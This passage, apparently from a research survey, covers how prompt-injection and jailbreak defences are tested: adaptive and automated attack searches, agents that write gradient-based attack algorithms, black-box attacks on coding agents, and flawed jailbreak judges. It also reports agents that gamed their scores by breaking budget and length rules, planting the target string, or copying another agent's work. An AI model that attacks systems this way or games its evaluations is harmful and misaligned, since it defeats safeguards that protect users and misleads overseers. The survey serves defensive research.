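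A low ASR under AutoDojo is weaker evidence about a defence than a high one. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo reached an ASR of only 5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests used different models, cases and budgets. AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the stock attack because it must return a newly written injection even when an old one works better. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stock attack succeeded in 50% of cases and AutoDojo in 35%.

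Ma and colleagues also found that the attack's success depends on how much of the task the user leaves open. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases where the user specified the whole task and in 54% of cases where the user let outside material determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection can then pass as ordinary data, because the agent is already looking for tasks in that material. Only 24 of the 389 test cases were this open, so the average ASR may understate the risk for agents with more freedom.

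*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found larger drops on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Its attacker model rewrites an injection in ten styles. If none works, it revises them, making an injection subtler if the defence caught it and more forceful if the model ignored it. The table gives averages over 13 datasets, with a small model, Qwen3-4B, doing the tasks. The static attack combines several known tricks, and utility is measured without an attack.

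| Defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

PISanitizer was among the weakest defences under the adaptive attack, but a developer who saw only the static results would choose it, because it appeared to stop nearly everything with no downside. Attention Tracker kept the attack success rate near zero by flagging so much harmless text that the system became almost useless. SecAlign++, a model trained to ignore injections, offered the best compromise, although it also lost a good deal of utility.

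Geng and colleagues also tested an attack that plants false information in the documents a model uses to answer questions. The attacker's task closely resembles the user's, and the planted text may contain no instruction for a defence to detect. The attack success rate was 81% with or without PIGuard. A defence can't recognise such an attack without knowing which facts are true.

### First attempts and later ones

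Recent models often resist an attacker's first attempt, which can make them look safer than they are. For *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to customers. An attacker model has up to 15 rounds to make the defending model break a rule. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the defending model does not. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests.

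On the first attempt, attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

An attacker with 15 attempts has more chances to succeed by luck, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who had 15 attempts but couldn't see either won none. At least in those scenarios, the attackers succeeded by learning from the defender's replies.

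When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, 67% worked again on the same model but only 12% worked on a different one. Attacks collected against one model may therefore be a poor test of another, which helps explain why fixed lists of attacks have such low success rates.

The overall rates hid large differences between scenarios. In a larger follow-up, Opus leaked a previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests, and Gemini did so in three. When the attacker invented an authority to get a paper accepted, Gemini complied 26 times out of 60 and Opus never did.

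The exact rates depend heavily on the scoring. The models had no working tools, so a program checked their answers for forbidden content or decisions. Under a broader version of that check, the main experiment had 152 successes instead of 108. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender also had only five contests.

### Defences outside the model

A defence that runs as ordinary code outside the model has an advantage, because an attacker's prompts can't change its rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defended configurations with an undefended one. Each had three secrets, such as a login token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters turned off. An evolutionary attacker made ten attempts per round to extract the secrets, for up to 500 rounds.

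Five defences used alone, including security instructions and input screening, eventually leaked secrets, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Most had leaked only fragments of the prompt in a 25-round test. The only configurations that leaked nothing were the two with an output filter, a program that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on them.

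This task is very narrow. The filter works because the defender knows exactly which strings must not get out. No such list exists for dangerous advice, and an output filter can't stop a payment that an agent has already made. The perfect score is also partly due to the scoring method. Both the filter and the scorer look for exact matches, so an answer that encoded a secret could pass the filter and still count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their company, Swept AI, sells this kind of testing.

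Their conclusion that only output filtering held also somewhat understates how well the other defences worked. A configuration with every defence except the output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret is worth 0.3, so no complete secret got out.

For agents, the closest equivalent is a program that limits tool calls. AutoDojo made no progress against one such program, Progent, on GPT-4o-mini. Progent also held up in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), where it reduced the average ASR from 26% to 4%, and an attack written specifically to beat it reached only 3%. However, this was a weak test, because the attack was a single hand-written template and did slightly worse than the standard one. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any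 outside material, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They therefore did not show that such defences can be broken, though they note that fixing the plan in advance rules out many useful tasks.

### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

A defender could reply that a breakable defence is still worthwhile if it makes attacks hard enough. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this difficulty aside and asked only whether an attacker with ample resources could succeed. They agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

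*TRACE* (2026) offers a way to measure this benefit. If an attacker spends an average of $\bar{b}$ on each target, the cost per success $\hat{c}$ and the defence's robustness index (DRI) are

$$\hat{c}=\frac{\bar{b}}{\mathrm{ASR}},\qquad \mathrm{DRI}=\frac{\hat{c}_{\text{defended}}}{\hat{c}_{\text{undefended}}}$$

A defence that makes each success ten times as expensive has an index of 10, even if every attack eventually works.

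Nasr and colleagues' figures for PIGuard allow a rough estimate of the index, using the median number of queries in place of the average. Without a defence, a success on Gemini 2.5 Pro takes about 13 queries. With PIGuard, the attack succeeds in 71% of cases, after about 46 queries, and fails in the other 29% after using all 800. That comes to about 265 queries per case, or 370 per success, for an index of nearly 30. If the attacker gave up after 200 queries, by which point the search had usually stopped making progress, the index would be about 10. Either increase is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a program can send a few hundred queries cheaply. PIGuard also reduces the agent's utility by nearly half.

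Other defences make attacks harder without this loss. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on injections found by search, with no noticeable loss of utility. With 800 attempts per task, Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded against this model on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. The SecPO team includes Chawin Sitawarin, who developed that attack for the earlier study, so they are unlikely to have run it badly.

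The attacker's budget still matters against the strongest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the full budget. The 66% figure is the relevant one for a determined attacker rather than a casual one.

The cost per success also matters less when an attacker can reuse what it finds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, which works on a set share of all requests in an area of harm. For some models and areas, no candidate jailbreak reached that share, and the estimated cost was at least $14,200 with 95% confidence. That estimate depends on the candidates tested, and a better search could find a universal jailbreak for less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point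 Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for about $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop, and Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers.

Making attacks harder helps when attackers have small budgets or can't reuse their successes. But a developer who claims that benefit needs to measure how much effort a search aimed at the defence takes. A near-zero ASR on stock attacks doesn't provide that estimate. PIGuard and MELON both had a 0% ASR on stock attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet half of the successful searches against MELON needed no more than 20 queries.

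## Can AI agents write better attack algorithms than researchers have?

Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defence themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that nobody could automate this work. By 2026, AI agents could do much of it. When given a working test and a library of published attacks, they write algorithms that beat the published ones on most tests, mainly by combining and retuning those attacks.

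The technique is called autoresearch, after a project that the researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Without human help, an AI agent writes a method as code, tests it, reads the result and tries again.

### How the search works

In *Claudini*, Alexander Panfilov, Peter Romov and colleagues ran coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in such a loop. In each round, the agent reads a log of its earlier rounds, along with the code and results of existing attacks. It then writes a new attack in Python, runs a fixed test on it, and notes in the log what to try next.

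Like GCG, each program searches for a suffix that lowers the token-forcing loss, which falls as the target model becomes more likely to produce a chosen text. The agent's score is the loss its program reaches.

The agents started with a library of 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026. Some swap tokens as GCG does, some treat tokens as continuous quantities, and some use no gradients. Several include components that only help with jailbreaks, such as a penalty for refusals or a score from a judge. The researchers removed most of these components to compare the optimisers alone. A method that ranks low in their comparison may therefore still be a strong jailbreak attack in its original form.

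Every program gets the same amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a model with $N$ parameters, $i$ input tokens and $o$ output tokens, the researchers estimate

$$\mathrm{FLOPs}_{\text{forward}} = 2N(i+o),\qquad \mathrm{FLOPs}_{\text{backward}} = 4N(i+o)$$

Testing a candidate suffix requires a forward pass, and computing a gradient also requires a backward pass. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 25 tokens in total, a forward pass takes $3.5\times10^{11}$ FLOPs. The final comparison's budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs would allow about 290,000 such passes, slightly more than the 256,000 evaluations in a run of the original GCG. A fixed budget matters because a program could otherwise win by running longer.

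In the main experiment, the agents developed their attack programs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and each attack had to make the model output a random string of tokens. Random strings are unrelated to harm, so a program can't score well by exploiting how a model phrases its refusals. The researchers then tested the finished programs on new random strings, on models the agents had never used, and against a real defence.

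### What the new algorithms achieved

The table shows the average loss per token on Qwen2.5-7B. I-GCG-LSGM, a descendant of GCG, was the strongest published method once tuned. Optuna is a standard program for tuning parameters automatically. The GPT-5.5 row leaves out a shortcut that its agent found.

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on strings used in the search | Loss on new strings |
|---|---|---|
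| I-GCG-LSGM, published settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| I-GCG-LSGM, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Agent running Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Agent running Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agent running GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Agent running GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

At a loss of 0.26, the model typically gives each token of the string a probability of about 77%, compared with about 9% at a loss of 2.45.

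The advantage mostly carried over to other models. Across five models, two of which no agent had used, the best algorithms from the Claude run averaged a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method from the library. But none of them matched a tuned GCG on Llama-2-7B, and an unmodified method from the library beat all of them on the small model Gemma-2-2B.

The researchers next took the algorithms developed on random strings and used them for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads. The injection had to make the model reply with one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best algorithms from the Opus and Kimi runs succeeded on all 50 held-out tasks, compared with 92% for GPT-5.5's algorithm and 82% for the best tuned library method. The agents had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection, so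 they hadn't tailored their algorithms to this defence. However, each algorithm still optimised its suffixes against the defended model, which required access to the model's gradients.

The 100% figure is for forcing one word, which is much easier to specify than making an agent carry out a harmful action with its tools. The attacks also operated directly on tokens, and some of the suffixes may not turn back into the same tokens once written out as text. An attacker who can only plant text in a document couldn't use those suffixes.

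For a second target, the agents searched directly against the defended model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether a request breaks a safety policy. The suffix had to make the model skip its reasoning and declare a dangerous request harmless. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best algorithms from two separate runs reached ASRs of 75% and 80%, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The two runs differed by only two requests, but each beat the earlier method by at least 11. These figures come from the November 2026 revision of *Claudini*. A figure of 40% from an earlier version still appears in an appendix. The ASR here measures how often the filter let a request through, not whether another model would then have answered it.

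### Where the improvement came from

The agents invented little and made the most progress by combining published methods. The Claude agent's first attempt on random strings mixed several variants of GCG and reached a loss of 5.24, so the agent abandoned it. The agent's sixth attempt combined two other methods from the library, ADC and LSGM, and reached a loss of 0.54 after some tuning.

ADC is one of the methods that treat tokens as continuous. At each position in the suffix, it keeps a set of weights over the whole vocabulary and adjusts them by following the gradient. It gradually forces most of the weights to zero, until each position is close to a single real token. This does less damage to the result than converting it into tokens all at once, as older methods of this kind did. LSGM weakens the part of the gradient that flows back through certain layers of the model. Its designers had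 used it with token swaps, and the agent applied it to ADC.

In a separate run, the Kimi agent arrived at the same combination, and its algorithm differs from one of the best in Claude's run only in a few numerical settings. Both agents had read the same library, so this agreement suggests the library contained a good combination that nobody had tried.

Most of the attempts were tuning. The method behind Claude's best result on random strings went through 46 variants that changed only its parameters. Some changes that looked structural were also close to tuning. For example, Claude's agent changed ADC to sum the losses of its parallel searches instead of averaging them, which amounts to using a larger step size.

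The newest ideas were ways to escape a suffix that no small change could improve. One program replaced random tokens when a search stopped making progress. Another returned to the best point found so far before making the random changes. In the run on random strings, neither beat the plain combination of ADC and LSGM. In the second run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the best algorithm did include such a step. It repeatedly changed a few tokens of the best suffix and searched again from there, making smaller changes as the budget ran down.

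The library was essential. When the researchers gave an agent only GCG to start from, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Without the library, the agent also did worse than a standard tuning program, which reached 1.70 by tuning I-GCG-LSGM, a good published method.

To test whether agents won only because they spent more effort on tuning, the researchers used Optuna to tune 25 of the library's methods with 100 trials each, the same number of experiments that an agent could run. Optuna improved the scores on the strings used for tuning, but some of its settings overfitted to those strings and the model used, and did worse on others. The clearest case was ADC, whose loss after tuning fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose on all four other models, including from 2.57 to 5.74 on Llama-3-8B.

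Agents overfitted too. The losses of the GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 algorithms roughly doubled on new strings, and GLM-5.1's algorithm ended up well behind the tuned I-GCG-LSGM. The better agents had an advantage over Optuna because they could change a method's structure as well as its settings. Gautam and colleagues found the same advantage when they let an agent rewrite a whole jailbreak program instead of adjusting its numbers.

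### Agents that gamed the score

The agents also reward-hacked, improving their scores without finding better attacks. In the first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, Claude's agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one, so that the program benefited from far more computation than its budget allowed. These tricks took up roughly half of the run's 189 versions and cut the reported loss from about 1.2 to 0.03.

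Testing the programs on held-out requests exposed these tricks. A lucky starting point or an inherited suffix helps only with the requests the agent used to find it, so the programs did poorly on new ones.

Testing on held-out data of the same kind didn't expose every shortcut. Within eight attempts, the GPT-5.5 agent found that the suffix was long enough to hold the string it had to make the model produce, so it could put that string into the starting suffix. A model that has just read a string repeats it easily. This works on any string, and the program's loss on new random strings was 0.04, lower than that of any legitimate algorithm. The shortcut didn't transfer to a different task, attacking Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the program did worse than the best tuned library method. The researchers left the program out of their main comparison and told the agent not to use the shortcut.

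In another run, a Codex agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked up the Claude agent's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. The agents' written rules forbade overriding the length and budget settings but didn't make it impossible. An attack found by an agent needs the same scrutiny as a defence, including a test on a task other than the one the agent optimised it for.

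### When the agent must prepare the target itself

The agents in *Claudini* started with a working model, working gradients and a scoring script. Someone attacking a new defence usually has to set these up first, and an earlier experiment suggests this can be the harder part.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 came from code published with research papers or from other people's reimplementations. The other 24 came from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten known defences to be as simple and readable as possible. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images and had to write a program that altered the images within a strict limit. An attack succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original level.

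| Model running the agent | Course versions broken | Research versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 | 6 of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 | 11 of 51 |

The agent that did better on the tidy exercises did worse on the real code. Anyone who tested only on the exercises would have overestimated both agents and picked the wrong one.

Both models are now far behind the frontier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The record of where the agents got stuck is more useful. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. The agent had to make the defence run as a function from an image to class probabilities, make that function differentiable, take one step along the gradient to check that the direction was useful, and then repeat that step many times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research versions through the first step, 22 through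 the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last, so 29 of its 40 failures happened before it had a gradient to follow.

Old software caused many of the failures. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures were in attack technique, such as when a defence had obfuscated gradients and the agent never found the right repair. Giving it the paper that had already broken the defence didn't help much.

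A defence can survive an agent's attacks for reasons unrelated to its security. If the agent can't get the code to run, or follows a broken gradient without noticing, the attack success rate will be low. Before counting a failed search as evidence that the defence works, a developer should check that the same agent can break an undefended version of the system.

### Searching without access to the weights

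Agents can also run this kind of search on systems whose weights they can't read. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attacked Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The researchers ran both programs with MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three models from other companies. The attacker could see the public tools and the target's responses, but not the target's weights or private instructions. Depending on the test, it acted as the user or planted text in material that the target would read.

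This search is meant to produce explanations as well as attacks. In each round, one agent proposes why the target might fail and states what observation would disprove that explanation. Another agent then writes an attack based on it. After the attack runs, a third agent reads the full record of the target's actions and decides whether they confirm the explanation, refute it or are inconclusive. Stating the explanation in advance prevents the system from inventing one to fit a lucky success.

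One explanation was that the target accepts a claim of ownership as proof of permission. This failure is possible when a privileged action has no separate authorisation check. The explanation would be wrong if the target were seen verifying ownership. The search confirmed the explanation eight times and never refuted it.

The system keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, one of which must include a successful attack. The confirmations $n_{\text{conf}}$ must also make up a large enough share of the conclusive tests $n_{\text{obs}}$:

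$$\frac{n_{\text{conf}}+1}{n_{\text{obs}}+2}\ge 0.6$$

The search keeps an explanation confirmed in three of four tests, which scores 0.67, but not one confirmed in three of five, which scores 0.57. Across 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, it kept 117 explanations, which fell into eight families. The largest involved false claims of authorisation, and the next largest involved splitting a harmful act into steps that each looked harmless.

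In the final test, the system had to choose one of its explanations for each held-out task and write a single attack, with no retries. It succeeded 47.0% of the time on average. The best of five earlier search methods, Gautam and colleagues' AutoRISE, succeeded 32.8% of the time under the same rule.

Part of this gap comes from the new system's stronger models. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the earlier methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to generate attacks during the search. When Mao and colleagues repeated the search with Qwen-3.7-Max against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the new system tied with the best of four earlier methods on one benchmark and was one point ahead on another. On the third, it still led by 34% to 23%. This comparison did not include AutoRISE.

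The benchmarks' own published attacks were also surprisingly competitive. Averaged in the same way, they succeeded about 37% of the time, more often than any of the earlier search methods, and they slightly beat the new system on one of the three benchmarks. This is partly because the single-attempt rule prevented methods that normally adjust an attack to each target from doing so. The result shows that a search can produce good reusable knowledge, but not which method would break the most targets if repeated attempts were allowed.

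A separate critic agent reviewed the explanations every ten rounds, looking for gaps, weak reasoning and reward hacking. In one setting, removing it lowered the success rate during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered the rate on held-out tasks by 17.8 points. As with Claude's lucky starting points, the problem did not show in the score during the search.

Defenders can use the recorded conditions to decide what to repair. For each family of failures, Mao and colleagues wrote a patch, such as an authorisation check before a privileged action. Together, the patches cut the ASR on one benchmark by 41 points, to about 35%. This was a static test that replayed attacks found before the patches existed, so an attacker who searched again might find ways around them.

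### Is surviving autoresearch a fair minimum?

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at minimum withstand the attacks found by autoresearch, and that one that doesn't can't credibly be called robust. The argument is strong because the attacks in common use are far from their best. Tuning alone substantially improved several published methods, so a defence tested against an attack with its original settings may have faced a much weaker version of that attack.

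Cost is a weak objection, because many university groups can obtain what the researchers used: ordinary subscriptions of between $20 and $200 and five A100 processors. With GPT-5.5, an experiment on random strings took about 19 minutes on average, so 100 experiments would take around 32 hours. Testing the finished attacks on large models needed more powerful hardware, as does any serious evaluation of such models. Developers can already run the loop against their own work. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it for 50 rounds against their own defence.

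The need for white-box access is a more serious limitation, because outside evaluators, unlike the developer, often can't read a model's weights. Gradients also don't work against some defences. A program that limits an agent's tool calls, for example, has no token-forcing loss to reduce, so the search has to try attacks and observe what the agent does, as Mao and colleagues did. AutoDojo, the search by Ma and colleagues, is cheap and also needs no weights. The minimum would have to be a search suited to the defence, and the algorithms from *Claudini* are one example.

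White-box access also affects what a successful attack proves. Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so any attacker can do what the researchers did. If a company keeps its model private, limits queries and blocks gibberish, a successful white-box attack would refute a claim that the model itself is robust, but not necessarily a claim that the service stops outsiders.

How hard it is for a defence to survive an automated search depends on the agent running the search. The GLM-5.1 agent produced a weaker algorithm than a published method with good settings, and so did an agent without the library. "Survived autoresearch" therefore means little unless the developer also reports which model ran the search, what it started from, how many experiments it ran and how well its attacks worked on other systems.

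Even a strong agent's results give only a lower bound on what attackers can do. The researchers make this point about their own results, since their agents mostly recombined known ideas. They suspect the setup held the agents back, because each experiment was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would stop midway to investigate why a search was failing. People also find attacks that programs miss, as in Nasr and colleagues' contest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms can both consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems, and cites a competition that yielded more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 such systems.

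## How often does the automatic judge miscount successful attacks?

A judge's error rate depends on which outputs it grades. On mixed collections of human-labelled answers, the better judges are wrong about 5% to 12% of the time. They do much worse on attack outputs that another judge has already flagged as harmful. In a large audit of such outputs, several widely used judges were barely more accurate than a coin flip. Because an attack success rate (ASR) counts flagged outputs, a judge can do well in validation and still inflate the ASR.

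### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

A search is rewarded for the judge's mistakes as well as for real successes. Some attacks use the judge directly and can exploit its mistakes. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, changes its suffix to make the judge more likely to flag the target's answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) calls this explicit judge hacking, although the designers of such attacks don't intend it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes an extreme case from a training experiment. A judge decided which of a model's answers to reasoning problems were correct, and it often accepted answers that were almost empty. After training on those verdicts, the model stopped solving the problems and produced almost empty answers instead.

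Other attacks benefit from the judge's mistakes simply by making many attempts. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, samples an answer each time, and keeps the answer that the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ harmless answers is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If the judge wrongly flags one answer per thousand, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10% after 100 samples. It is almost 100% after 10,000, the most samples that Schwinn and colleagues' attack used on a request. At that point, a model that never complied would count as broken on nearly every request. Real errors are less independent than this calculation assumes, but Beyer and colleagues recommend that any attack with many attempts account for the judge's false positives.

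Schwinn and colleagues treat PAIR, ordinary GCG and unmodified requests as free of judge hacking. This is debatable for PAIR, because its attacker model normally receives a judge's score after each attempt.

### An audit of flagged outputs

Schwinn and colleagues ran these five attacks on 100 HarmBench behaviours and four open models: Gemma 3 1B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people then scored 6,642 of those it flagged, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the answer wouldn't have worked.

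People rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives the percentages the other way round, with 78% harmful, but the counts are more believable. The paper also reports that the number of outputs falls with each step up the scale, so the top three scores, which count as harmful, can't hold more than 60% of them.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3. They used 2,746 of the outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of attack and model. The four judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by flagging everything.

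Three changes from the data used to validate judges can lower their accuracy:

- **The attack** can distort the model's output, so that it no longer resembles the harmful text the judge learned from.
- **The target model** has its own style. On unmodified requests, HarmBench's judge was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for the larger Gemma.
- **The subject matter** affects how obvious the harm is. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

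These changes interact, so an attack that is hard to judge on one model can be easier on another. Adjusting the score at which a judge flags an output didn't help. For Llama's outputs, JailJudge gave a harmful output a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

Beyer and colleagues found similar variation in a much larger dataset, though without human labels. They ran two judges on 5.27 million outputs, and the attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks. The gap also varied by up to 24% between models, although all four derived from the same model.

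Schwinn and colleagues labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as successful attacks, so their audit can't be used to estimate how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. The audit also leaves out plain refusals, which make up most of an attack's results and which any judge should recognise. The "coin flip" therefore describes accuracy on flagged outputs, and accuracy over a whole evaluation would be much higher.

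*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two labelled datasets that no judge had filtered in this way. The best method, JADES, was right 92% of the time on one and 95% on the other. HarmBench's classifier, which did badly in the audit, reached 88% on the first. However, neither dataset includes Best-of-N or GCG-REINFORCE, and the developers of two of the six methods created the datasets.

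A judge with high overall accuracy can also count many failed attacks as successes. On Mu's second dataset, where only 22% of answers were successful jailbreaks, the judging method from the JailbreakBench benchmark classified 85.5% of answers correctly. However, 35% of the answers it flagged as successful jailbreaks were not.

### Correcting the attack success rate

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. Schwinn and colleagues use it to correct the ASR:

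$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{true}} \approx \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}} \times \text{precision}$$

Suppose an attack has a reported ASR of 60% over 100 tasks, and people find that half of the flagged outputs are harmful. The precision is 0.5, so the corrected ASR is 30%. The correction can change which of two attacks looks stronger, as in this invented example:

| Attack | Reported ASR | Precision | Corrected ASR |
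|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 30% |
| B | 45% | 0.8 | 36% |

The same thing happened in one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, where Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate but the lowest corrected rate. A researcher who relied on the judge would have chosen the least effective attack as the best.

A judge's precision has to be measured on the attack being evaluated. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a precision of 0.835 for HarmBench's classifier on 596 labelled outputs and suggests reducing attack success rates from that judge by about 16%. That may be reasonable for similar outputs, but the audit suggests it would be far too little for some attacks.

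The formula also leaves out successes that the judge missed. Suppose the judge missed 10 real successes among the 40 tasks it didn't flag for attack A. It then caught 30 of 40 real successes, so its recall is 0.75. Dividing the corrected ASR by the recall gives the true ASR, 30% / 0.75 = 40%.

Statisticians often write the full correction in terms of two error rates, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

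$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{true}}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is recall, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly flags. In the example, the judge flagged 30 of 60 failures, so the FPR is 0.5 and the result is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5), again 40%.

This version needs a judge that is clearly better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator, TPR minus FPR, is small. If the TPR were 0.55 and the FPR 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the reported ASR would move the corrected ASR by 20 points. Researchers can reuse the two rates for another model only if the judge has the same error rates on both models, which the audit casts doubt on.

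### When judges miss successes

For some judges, missed successes are the larger problem. Gao's 596 outputs came from HarmBench's validation set, and people labeled about 45% of them harmful. The precision and recall that Gao reports imply an ASR of 53% for HarmBench's classifier and 3% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. Correcting for precision alone would lower that 3% slightly, moving it further from the human figure. Gao tested only small models as general-purpose judges and didn't tune their prompts, so a larger model with a better prompt might miss far fewer successes.

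A strict judge can also make a model look safer than it is. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts an answer as a success only if it passes three automated checks, for compliance, relevance, and enough of the expected harmful details. On 600 attempts labelled by people, this system wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. In biology it missed 33%. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67%, below the 75% that the leaderboard requires in an area of harm to call a jailbreak universal.

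### Deliberate attacks on judges

The errors described so far arise without anyone attacking the judge. Gao also tested deliberate attacks, which added harmless text around harmful outputs that the judges had classified correctly. Putting a refusal in front of the output changed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts of three small general-purpose models, but almost never changed those of HarmBench's classifier. However, that classifier's weights are public, and a short run of GCG found suffixes that changed its verdict on 21 of 30 outputs. Two people checked 80 of the altered outputs across these tests, and all were still harmful.

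*Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes to outputs increased a judge's miss rate on harmful outputs by as much as 24 percentage points. Such errors can distort benchmark results even when nobody is cheating. For example, a model that apologises before complying could get a low attack success rate (ASR) because the apology causes the judge to miss harmful outputs.

Keeping a judge's weights private gives only partial protection. One attack in Al Masoud and colleagues' review used gradients to search for text that made a judge prefer the attacker's answer. Text optimised on Llama 3 8B also worked 79% of the time on GPT-4. In another study in the review, small edits to the judge's written instructions lowered its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on the benchmark used to validate it stayed good. Most of the judges in these studies are now old, so the exact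 rates are weak evidence about current models.

Using several judges helps against some of these attacks. The review cites a study in which committees of seven different models reduced the success rate of injected instructions to between 10% and 19%. But a committee can't correct errors that its members share. Schwinn and colleagues found several behaviours on which their judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong.

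### What the remedies cost

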